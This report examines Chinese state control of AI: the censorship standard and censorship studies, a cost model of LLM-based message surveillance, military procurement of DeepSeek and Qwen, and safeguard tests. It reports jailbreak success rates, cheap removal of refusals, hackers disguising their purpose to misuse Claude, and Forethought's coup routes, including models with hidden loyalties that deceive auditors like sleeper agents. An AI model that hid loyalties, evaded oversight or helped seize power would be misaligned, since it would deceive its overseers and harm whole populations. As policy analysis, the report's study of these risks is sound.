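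A national standard that took effect in November 2025 covers both training data and the finished model. Ryan and colleagues explain that developers must reject any data source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". Developers must also check at least 4,000 items from each training dataset by hand, and 96% must pass. They must test the finished model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample must be acceptable.

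The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system and history. A developer therefore has to train the model on which political questions it may answer and how, because a model that refused them all would fail.

Studies of the models have found a lot of censorship, but the amount depends on the questions.

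| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo, a software-testing company, January 2025 | 1,360 prompts on subjects that are sensitive in China | DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% or gave a stock official answer |
| CAISI, September 2025 | Questions that invite official Chinese narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading narratives as American ones |
| CrowdStrike, a security company, November 2025 | Requests to R1 for computer code | 19% of the code had serious flaws, rising to 27% when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet |
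| Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026 | 145 questions about Chinese politics | DeepSeek refused 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%; OpenAI's and Meta's models refused under 3% |

Promptfoo chose prompts that were likely to trigger censorship, which probably explains most of the difference between its figure and Pan and Xu's. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models censored more than American ones even in English, where uncensored material is easier to find. They took this as a sign that developers' deliberate choices matter more than gaps in the training data. CrowdStrike's result looks like a side effect, since developers have no obvious reason to want worse code for Tibet.

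Censorship can affect images as well as text. Ryan and colleagues tested models with 200 politically sensitive images and found that the censorship worked at several levels. Ryan, in Inter Press Service's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), describes an effort that goes beyond deleting material. Users who get a refusal can at least tell that the subject is sensitive, whereas a fluent answer that leaves out a massacre gives them no reason to look further.

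People who run an open-weight model themselves can avoid much of this censorship, because the filter stays on the developer's servers and further training can undo some of the tuning. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. This helps people in China little, because they mostly use registered apps.

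### What changes when a model can read

The Chinese state can already collect data easily. The country had about 176 million surveillance cameras in 2016, and the messaging service WeChat lacks end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read messages. Staff time limits how much of this material anyone can examine. The finding that cameras reduced unrest only when police also had facial recognition is consistent with that limit.

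Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 10 million residents who each send 50 messages a day. A human reviewer needs six seconds per message, works eight hours a day and costs $15,000 a year. A language model processes 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per message, including its instructions, at $0.30 per million tokens.

| | Human reviewers | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a day | 500 million | 500 million |
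| Work per message | 6 seconds | 100 tokens |
| Work per day | 833,000 hours | 50 billion tokens |
| Reviewers needed | About 104,000 | None for the first reading |
| Cost per year | About $1.6 billion | About $5.5 million |

The human operation would need more people than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a country of 16 million. No city would pay for that, but the model would cost a few hundred times less and could read every message instead of a sample.

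However, the model will make mistakes. Suppose one message in 100,000 is of real interest to the police, which makes 5,000 a day. The model catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. Every day the police would receive 4,500 correct alerts and about 5 million false ones. If an officer needs ten minutes to check each alert, the city would need about 104,000 officers, as many as it would have needed to read everything without the model.

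A stronger model helps here because it makes fewer mistakes. If it wrongly flagged only one harmless message in 10,000, about 1,100 officers could check all the alerts. The police could also keep the cheap model and have a better one review each alert along with the sender's earlier messages. At 5,000 tokens per alert and $3 per million tokens, this review would cost about $27 million a year. The second model would be less useful if it misunderstood the same jokes and slang as the first.

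These calculations assume that the police want to avoid punishing innocent people. In Xinjiang, officials detained two-thirds of the people flagged in that week of June 2017, on criteria that had little to do with crime. A police force that acts on nearly every alert doesn't need officers to check them, and the people it wrongly detains suffer for its mistakes. Samantha Hoffman, who studied Chinese surveillance at ASPI, told ICIJ that this randomness was useful to the state, because people who can't tell what is forbidden are afraid all the time.

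A more accurate system could lead to fewer wrongful detentions in places like Xinjiang. Elsewhere in China it would probably make repression worse, because officials who can't detain people en masse could find and threaten the few people organising a strike. With AGI, the police could have the equivalent of a competent detective reading everything each resident writes and comparing it with their travel, spending and friendships. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count AI-enabled control over hundreds of millions of people among AI's catastrophic risks. Surveillance on that scale could also help rulers stay in power.

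### Bad data, rival agencies and dishonest officials

A better model can't make up for information that the police don't have. The June 2017 bulletin reported that some flagged people could not be found, and that others had died but someone else was still using their identity cards. A capable model could detect that a dead man's card was being used to buy train tickets, but it might still be unable to identify the person using it.

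Chinese agencies also keep separate records. China's police ministry has been trying to combine its own databases since about 2000. Yet when someone's phone or identity card disappeared from the Xinjiang platform, officials could record by hand that the person had left the region. Human Rights Watch took this as a sign that the platform might not be connected to similar systems in other provinces. Agencies have reasons to withhold data, since a local government that shares everything with Beijing also shares evidence of its own failures. Only an order from above or a deal between the agencies would get them to share it.

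Officials may also report what their superiors want to hear. The Xinjiang app scored them on the tasks they completed, which gave tired officials a reason to submit careless or invented reports. A model that learned from those reports would repeat their mistakes. But AI might also make officials easier to supervise. The app already recorded an officer's location with every submission, so even a simple program could catch someone who reported a house visit while sitting in the police station. A stronger system could compare thousands of reports and detect that an official had copied the same answers for every family in a village.

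Ordinary people also adapt. They can use code words, speak in person or avoid politics. Language models are much better than keyword lists at interpreting code words, but they can't analyse a conversation that no device recorded. If everyone knows that a model monitors their messages, those messages will also become a worse guide to what people really think. The government might accept that, since people who are afraid to discuss a protest will find it hard to organise one.

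### What would state ownership add?

State-owned companies built much of the Xinjiang platform. The main supplier was a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned military contractor. Another subsidiary, the camera maker Hikvision, won a contract to provide equipment. The app used maps from Baidu, a private company. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app also used facial recognition from Face++, another private company, but later said that this code did not work in the version it had examined.

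The companies that sell AI for censorship are mostly private. Cheng and Lim note that the firms the science ministry has named national champions in AI are also mostly private. They see the state's minority stakes and reliance on subsidies as reasons to doubt that the system is simply autocratic. But the arrangement may be no better for people under surveillance. Tencent doesn't need a state owner to sell censorship software, because the law creates the demand and the sales are profitable.

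State ownership would matter more for unprofitable work. No private company had a good commercial reason to build a Tibetan model for monitoring public opinion, so the government had to fund it. But it could do that through grants and contracts, without owning the developer. Ownership might make it easier to train a model on police records, if the legal restrictions are as strict as Cheng and Lim say.

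Public ownership could also make surveillance harder for outsiders to discover. ASPI found much of its evidence in company filings and job advertisements, which private firms publish because they need investors and staff. A state laboratory working only for the Ministry of State Security would publish much less.

A private developer might refuse to help. ChatGPT declined to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), and OpenAI banned the account and published what it had learned. A Chinese company could hardly do the same under the National Intelligence Law. Even OpenAI's refusal had a limited effect, since the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit a report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. Police can also avoid refusals by retraining an open-weight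 model, whether its developer is private or state-owned.

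## Does state control make military and intelligence misuse more likely?

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), buys AI from state arms makers, private firms and universities, and it can download models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot for free.

Many of the PLA's purchases would be ordinary for any army. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the PLA wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help draft medical records. The fear is that AI will also help the PLA and the intelligence services break into foreign computer networks, spread propaganda, choose targets and perhaps win a war over Taiwan.

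### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military research and supply. Deng Xiaoping started with something closer to the reverse in 1978, when he encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi Jinping has expanded it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes the policy's two aims as giving the army civilian technology and making its inefficient state suppliers compete. Officials now use the phrase less in public, but their aims don't seem to have changed.

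In peacetime, the policy relies mostly on inviting companies to take part. The army advertises contracts, and registered suppliers can get subsidies and a better reputation. In a war, the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 would oblige companies to let the state requisition their property.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 public notices of AI contracts the army awarded in 2023 and 2024 to see who supplies it in practice. They then looked closely at the 338 suppliers that had won at least two contracts.

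| | State-owned companies | Private companies | Universities and research institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 40 | 243 | 55 |
| Contracts | About 410 | 764 | 423 |
| Total published value | $242.9 million | $100.8 million | $43.4 million |
| Share of that value | 63% | 26% | 11% |
| Average published value | $747,000 | $170,000 | $161,000 |

The figure of 410 is estimated from the total and average values. Private companies won the most contracts, but the state-owned companies won much larger ones. China Electronics Technology Group, whose subsidiary was the main supplier of the Xinjiang platform, won 90 contracts. The most successful private company, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech translation system.

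The Seven Sons won about a quarter of the contracts that went to universities and institutes. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. East China Normal University won five, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had rated it a low risk for military ties.

The study counts a company as private if it doesn't describe itself as state-owned, which is a loose test. Sichuan Tengden, for example, counts as private, even though a former official of a state aircraft institute founded it and two provincial governments invested in it. The company sold the army's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown missions around Japan and Taiwan.

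The notices leave out classified contracts, and so probably the most sensitive work. The definition of AI is also broad enough to include drones and virtual-reality training. The contracts with published prices totaled $535.5 million, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year. The study is good evidence that private firms and civilian universities work for the army, but it can't show what share of the army's AI they supply.

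### DeepSeek and its rivals in the army

The leading private suppliers in that study make drones, satellite software and speech systems rather than frontier models. The army usually gets frontier models through another company. That company can download the weights DeepSeek publishes, for example, then adapt them and install them on military computers without DeepSeek's involvement or knowledge.

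The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports dozens of procurement notices, over about six months of 2025, for tools built on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a private hardware maker cleared for classified projects.

Some of the requests were plainly for offensive work. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reported in April 2026 that a unit in Anhui province had wanted a hacker training ground in March 2025 that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack". Other units wanted DeepSeek to help control unmanned vehicles in groups or to support "psychological attack". By May 2026 the army was asking for DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax's models together on an internal network with no internet connection, where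 the developers would be unable to see how soldiers used them.

Two US House committees examined many of these notices for a report in November 2026 and did not identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. Some Chinese military specialists doubt that the models are ready. The Jamestown Foundation cites complaints that R1 is too large for small drones and that DeepSeek's models sometimes suggest dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

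There is less evidence that the developers help the army directly. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, but gave no public proof. DeepSeek and the defence ministry did not answer Reuters' later questions about military use, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025). The House committees reported that people associated with an army unit for hacking and electronic eavesdropping had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had only "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the unit and the company, and did not say what the visitors discussed.

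### The Pentagon's list

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. Bloomberg's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had posted a version naming both in February and withdrawn it minutes later without explanation. The new list has 188 names, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. Tencent has been on the list since 2025 and wants to be removed. Alibaba denied being a military company or part of any military-civil fusion strategy, and Baidu called the allegation baseless.

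The listing stops a company from contracting directly with the Pentagon but has few other immediate legal effects (Fortune, 2026). It is also weaker evidence than its name suggests, because the law covers both companies that the Chinese army owns or controls and "military-civil fusion contributors". The second group can include a firm that receives certain government support for technology or operates in a military-civil fusion zone. In September 2025 an American judge upheld the listing of the drone maker DJI, even though the Pentagon had not shown that the Communist Party owned or controlled the company.

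NPR's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* links the Pentagon's longer list to US concern about Beijing's use of private businesses for military purposes. The Pentagon has in effect decided that private ownership says little about whether a Chinese company helps the army. The procurement notices generally support that view, though they don't prove that Alibaba sold Qwen to the army.

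### Three ways to get a model

The Chinese state can use a model that one of its own laboratories developed, order or buy one from a private company, or use a foreign or open-weight model without its maker's consent.

| Source of the model | What the state needs | Can the maker refuse? | Who could reveal the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state laboratory | Capable staff and enough compute | Hardly | Insiders |
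| A private Chinese company | Money or legal pressure | In principle, at great risk to the founder | Company staff, or readers of public tenders |
| A foreign or open-weight model | A disguised account or a download | Only if it runs the model itself and notices | The maker, if it runs the model |

State laboratories lag behind private companies in general-purpose models. But a system that recognises ships in radar images doesn't need a frontier language model, and state institutes have worked on such systems for years.

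Private Chinese companies have also carried out intelligence work. In February 2024 someone leaked internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai company that hacked foreign governments and dissidents for Chinese police and state security. American prosecutors, who charged eight i-Soon employees in March 2025, said the company's fee was between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. The state got the stolen messages without owning the company, and i-Soon's staff had a financial reason to find more victims.

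Chinese spies can also use foreign models. In September 2025 the American developer Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used its model, Claude, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies (Anthropic, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and found that AI did up to 90% of the work (Underhill, *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign*, 2025).

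Anthropic refuses to deal with the Chinese state and does not sell access to Claude in China, but the hackers disguised their purpose and the first attacks went ahead. Claude ran on servers Anthropic controlled, so the company could see how the hackers were using it and banned their accounts. If the same group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have been able to spot the misuse. Anthropic published little of its evidence, so outsiders have to rely largely on its word for who was responsible.

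Chinese military researchers also use foreign models to train their own. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reviewed more than 80 papers and patents for Reuters. The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*, another version of the story, describes an army intelligence unit that could not put a commercial model on its classified network. The unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. A model trained this way gains only some of the original's abilities, but the original's developer cannot withdraw the new model.

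A military can use an open-weight model without having any control over its developer. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science published a paper on a military chatbot they had built from Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it in China.

### What would ownership add?

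If the state owned DeepSeek, the army could get new models before anyone else. Early access would matter little while the company publishes its weights soon after training, since the army already gets them on the same day as everyone else. It would matter much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model scores about as well on a combined measure of hacking ability as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. A state with sole use of a leading model could have a head start of about that length, which is long enough to break into many networks.

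State ownership might also give the army first access to compute and engineers. Chips are scarce in China, and adapting a model to run drones takes engineers who understand the model. If the state owned the developer, it could assign both to military work. As a customer, the army has to compete with Alibaba's other customers or get a ministry to apply pressure.

Secrecy is probably a bigger gain, as it is for surveillance, because an army laboratory with its own model would not need to publish calls for bids. But the state can also keep a private supplier's work secret through classified contracts and the National Intelligence Law.

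A 2021 regulation on software flaws shows how much the state can obtain just by ordering companies to hand it over. Companies that supply network products in China must tell the industry ministry about flaws in those products within two days of learning of them. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the ministry's system passes these reports on to bodies linked to the Ministry of State Security. That ministry's hackers could learn of a flaw before the company has fixed it. The rule becomes more useful to them as AI finds more flaws, regardless of who owns the AI.

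The army can already remove refusals from an open-weight model, so state ownership would make little difference there. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), one of the two committees behind the November report, estimates that this costs a few thousand dollars in compute. Refusals by engineers are harder to get around, because the state would still need those engineers to build the next model.

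State ownership could make the army's AI worse. The Jamestown Foundation suggests that private firms win DeepSeek contracts because state-owned companies are slower to adapt. If the party turned DeepSeek into another state arms maker, some of its best engineers would probably leave for ByteDance or Tencent, and the army might get earlier access to a weaker model.

### How well do the safeguards work?

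Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testers usually check whether a model refuses a plain request, then whether they can get past the refusal with a "jailbreak", which rewords or disguises the request.

Chinese models' safeguards did poorly in early tests. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's most secure model in 2025 answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. More than six months later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but people with little skill got past its safeguards at least 98% of the time, according to *Security Stress Test*, from the research group FAR.AI.

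Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in tests by CAISI. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required it to develop an attack on a known software flaw. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, though fewer than other Chinese models. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks either.

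The next version of Z.ai's model, GLM-5.3, was more capable. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but there is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 is capable enough for weak safeguards to matter. The security firm Irregular found that it completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

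Chinese developers can make a model refuse when the state requires it, as they do with questions about Tiananmen. Their weaker safeguards against helping with hacking may therefore reflect the government's priorities as well as commercial haste. But stronger refusals would do little to stop an army that has the model's weights, and the same is true of American open-weight models.

### Who gains when the weights are public?

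The Chinese state could buy or demand Z.ai's models even if the company did not publish them. Publishing therefore gives Chinese agencies little they could not otherwise get, but it lets others use the models too, including Taiwan's army and software companies looking for flaws in their own products.

Criminals can also use Chinese models whose weights are public. Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Keeping the model's weights private would have made the attack harder, but it would also have let Chinese intelligence keep an advantage over the banks.

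The Chinese state cannot order an American developer to hand over its model. If the developer keeps the weights private, the PLA can use the model only if its hackers steal the weights or get access through disguised accounts. Publishing the weights gives the PLA a model it might not have been able to build.

A developer can also delay publication so that defenders can prepare. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. About five months later, GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too, but a hospital may take months to install a fix that an attacker can learn from in a day. If a Chinese developer delayed publication, state hackers could also demand the model during the delay.

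Publishing a model is hardest to justify when it could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have had biological weapons programmes without AI, so a monopoly on the model would add fairly little to their power, while its release could help small groups that could not otherwise succeed. Publication also offers little protection to someone the state is watching. A dissident in Chengdu can download the same model as the police, but the police also have surveillance cameras, access to people's messages and the power to arrest.

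## Could control of a powerful system make a ruler or party impossible to remove?

A ruler can arrest people only if police officers are willing to do it and soldiers will back the police when a crowd resists. In December 1989 a rally in Bucharest turned against the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu, who ordered his security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to go on using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a brief military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

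Most dictators who are forced out lose power to people they know. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik counted the authoritarian leaders who lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional process such as an election. He could establish the cause for 303 of them.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
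| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

The insiders came from the leader's inner circle, the government or the security forces. Svolik calls every such removal a coup, even if the army played no part. Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 is one example.

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that since the Cold War coups have accounted for a smaller share of these exits and popular revolts for a larger one, partly because there are far fewer military regimes. But a revolt also depends on insiders, since an unarmed crowd rarely wins if the army is willing to keep shooting.

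Svolik explains how a few autocrats escape the danger from insiders. A new leader usually depends on allies who could replace him, and only that threat stops him from taking more power than they agreed to. But rebelling is risky, so the allies may let a small power grab pass. If he gets away with several, they become too weak to threaten him, and he becomes what Svolik calls an established autocrat. Stalin became one after the purges of the 1930s, as did Mao Zedong in his later years. Such dominance is rare, and until now it has always ended by the time the ruler died.

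### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let one person or a very small group take over a state without winning over soldiers and officials. The AI systems they have in mind would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and a developer could run millions of copies of them. They describe three routes to such a takeover, and each could work in an autocracy as well as a democracy.

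A leader could become hard to remove by replacing people with AI systems that obey him. This can happen openly. Suppose an army buys robots to replace soldiers during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they follow his orders because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to obey both him and the law, but nobody decides which takes priority. If he later orders the robots to close the parliament, they may do it, whereas human soldiers might have refused.

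Hidden loyalties are more useful to someone without that authority, such as the head of an AI company. He could replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then have those systems train the next model to seem to serve its users while secretly serving him. Each model would pass the loyalty on to its successor. Eventually an army could test one of these models, find nothing wrong and use it to run drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agent" models that hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, but warned that auditors might miss it if their own AI was much weaker than the company's.

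The remaining route is exclusive access to dangerous capabilities, which could work even if the army used no AI. A few executives or officials might have sole use of a system that can design new weapons or find flaws in military software. They could secretly build drones in automated factories, or plan a political campaign that slowly strips courts and legislatures of their power. If the army did use robots, the group could hack them, and a single flaw might be enough to do so if the same company's AI had designed most of the robots.

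These routes can reinforce each other. For example, obedient AI engineers make it easier to hide a loyalty in the next model, and a leader with the best AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army.

A plotter may need only a small part of the army. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson tells Daniel Filan that he finds Naunihal Singh's account of military coups convincing. Singh argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers join them and the coup succeeds. Davidson thinks secret control of 10% of an army's robots could be enough for a coup if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

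No one has yet staged a coup in any of these ways, so the argument that they could succeed rests on reasoning about how coups work. The argument is strongest for openly replacing soldiers, because that requires no undetected deception or great technical lead, though it does require robots that can do a soldier's job.

### How much protection do numbers give?

Suppose an order needs *n* people to carry it out, and each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The probability that nobody refuses is 0.99^*n*.

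| People needed | Probability that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If a ruler needs a thousand soldiers, at least one will almost certainly refuse, but if ten technicians can direct a thousand robots instead, probably none of them will. This is the basic reason to worry about automating an army, though the calculation leaves out a lot.

A single refusal rarely stops an order. On 18 May 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army near Beijing, received orders to send 15,000 troops into the capital to impose martial law. According to the transcript of his court-martial, in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), he objected that the protests called for a political solution and that soldiers could not separate good people from bad in a mixed crowd. He refused to take part, but under pressure from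 his superiors he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, and the troops went to Beijing without him. At his trial, Xu pointed out in his defence that he had not obstructed them.

If an operation uses a thousand soldiers but can go ahead without 50 of them, independent refusals at a rate of 1% will almost never stop it, because on average only ten people refuse. Refusal matters when many soldiers refuse together, and Singh's account explains why they sometimes do. Each soldier has good reason to do what he expects the others to do, whether that is obeying or refusing. In an extreme case, the whole army refuses together one time in 100 and obeys the rest of the time. Each soldier still refuses with a probability of 1%, but the order now succeeds 99% of the time, whether it needs ten people or a million.

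Rulers also choose which soldiers to send. If careful selection cut the refusal rate to 0.1%, the chance that all thousand would obey would rise from 0.004% to 37%. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how Iran's government survived a huge uprising in January 2026. AI-driven street cameras had not kept people at home, so the government used live ammunition and brought in foreign militias, whose members presumably had fewer ties to the crowd. The death toll may have passed 30,000.

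Robots would take this selection further. Copies of the same model tend to respond in the same way to the same order, so if a thousand robots run the same model, either nearly all of them will obey or nearly all will refuse, depending largely on the model's training.

Today's models refuse some requests to help people take power. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests from users who wanted to gain power at someone else's expense. On average, the models refused 23.6% of the requests. They refused 13.8% when one person would lose out and 41.3% when a whole society would. The Chinese models refused somewhat more of these requests overall than the American ones, but the difference could be due to chance.

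These refusals offer little protection against a government. The models' average refusal rates ranged from 1% to 35% across all the requests to shift power, so a ruler could pick a compliant model. He could also retrain a model whose weights he held. The requests asked for help in general terms and didn't test whether a model controlling a weapon would disobey an unlawful order.

### What could change in China

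The Chinese Communist Party already rules China, so it wouldn't need a coup. AI could still make the leader less dependent on other senior party members, reduce the chance of reform when he dies, and extend the party's power abroad.

Xi Jinping already depends less on his colleagues than his recent predecessors did. Victor Shih, who studies Chinese elite politics at the University of California, San Diego, explained why in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. The Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, used to debate important decisions, and its members were formally equals who sometimes overruled the party leader. Many of those decisions have moved to smaller groups that Xi chairs, where nearly everyone ranks below him and nobody dares disagree. Shih says that Politburo members who drag their feet risk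 being purged.

Yet Xi still needs people to investigate his generals, protect him from them, and decide which papers reach his desk. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the army. The expulsions show how much power Xi has, but also that he did not trust men he had promoted himself.

AI would probably affect the relationship between a leader and his allies well before robots replaced soldiers. Allies who want to remove a leader have to sound each other out in secret, and a system that read every senior official's messages and tracked their meetings could expose them early. Svolik argues that regular meetings and formal rules have helped stabilise Chinese politics since the 1990s, partly because they let the leader's allies see what he is doing. A monitoring system that reported only to Xi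 would show him what his allies were doing without showing them any more about him. If it reported to the whole Standing Committee, it might strengthen the party without strengthening Xi against his colleagues. The public would be no freer in either case, but in the second the committee could still replace a disastrous leader.

Succession has been China's best opportunity for reform. Mao died on 9 September 1976. Four weeks later his successor, Hua Guofeng, ordered the arrest of Mao's widow and three of her allies, who all wanted to continue Mao's radical policies. The unit that had guarded Mao carried out the arrests. By the end of 1978 Deng Xiaoping was moving the country towards markets.

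Those guards could change sides because Mao could no longer reward or punish them. An AI system that controlled the guards' weapons and communications might keep following a dead leader's instructions, for instance by protecting the heir he had named. Xi is 73 and has no obvious successor, and the next party congress is due in 2027. Current AI could not run a security force on his behalf, so the risk applies more to a succession in the 2030s or later. AI might also make a succession more violent if rival leaders fought over who gives the system orders.

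The party's reach abroad matters because dissidents can now work from other countries, and foreign armies have sometimes removed dictators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a country with the most advanced technology could turn a temporary advantage into permanent dominance, for example by shaping international rules while it is ahead. Forethought adds that a coup in the leading country could ultimately give its leaders control over the rest of the world. It names the United States as the current leader and China as a possible future one.

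This is the least likely of the three changes at present, because China's best models are still months behind. Even if China took the lead, it would face other countries with nuclear weapons. It could more easily gain influence by selling surveillance and policing systems to friendly autocrats, who would then rely on Chinese engineers to keep the systems running.

### Could a regime last indefinitely?

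*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI could make a political order last for millions of years. Past regimes ended because leaders died, their successors wanted different things, officials lost faith, subjects rebelled or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI could remove all of these causes.

A regime would first need to preserve its founders' aims exactly. Human institutions do this badly because each generation reinterprets what it inherits, but computers can copy information almost perfectly. If each copy of a stored digit had a 1% chance of being corrupted each year, the regime could keep five copies and correct them every year by majority vote. The chance of three or more being corrupted in the same year would be about 0.001%, or one failure in roughly 100,000 years. More copies would reduce the chance further.

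The regime would then need officials who kept pursuing those aims. AGI systems could fill that role, since they don't age and the regime could regularly compare each one with a stored original and replace any that had changed. When a new situation arose, the regime could consult a system that understood in detail what the founders had wanted. Finally, the regime would need enough military and economic power that no outsider could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues claim that such a regime is technically feasible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build it.

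Holden Karnofsky finds the idea plausible but listed it among the weakest parts of his case for the importance of this century. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that it rested on some informal notes by Riedel rather than an in-depth technical report. *AGI and Lock-in* later supplied much of the missing detail.

The argument is most convincing about storing information and least convincing about power. It depends on developers being able to make an AGI system reliably pursue chosen aims, which nobody yet knows how to do. It also depends on the regime having no serious rivals, but China has several.

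A ruler might not want to fix his aims so firmly either. The party has stayed in power partly by abandoning its doctrines. Mao's successors dropped collective farming, and later leaders admitted private businessmen to the party. If Mao had been able to lock in his economic policies, the party might have become much poorer and weaker. It would be cleverer to lock in only the party's rule and leave everything else open to change.

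A regime can do enormous harm without lasting forever. If AI helped the party prevent any serious challenge through its next three leadership successions, most people now living in China would live under its rule for the rest of their lives.

### Isn't power concentrated already?

Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that power is still spread among many people even in countries without free and fair elections, where almost six billion people live. Chinese leaders who ignore voters still can't ignore every soldier, tax collector and engineer at once. AI could therefore matter even where one party already holds so much power, though some people doubt it would change much.

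In the short run, the doubters may be largely right. The party survived the protests of 1989 without AI, and few specialists expect it to fall next year. But a small change in annual risk adds up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year and that AI reduces this to 0.2%. The difference in any one year is less than two percentage points, but it lowers the chance of the regime falling within 50 years from 64% to about 10%.

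AI could also weaken the public's economic leverage over the government. Forethought compares AI to oil, which can make a government less accountable to its citizens because it no longer depends on their taxes. If AI systems did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a government that already ignored elections would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

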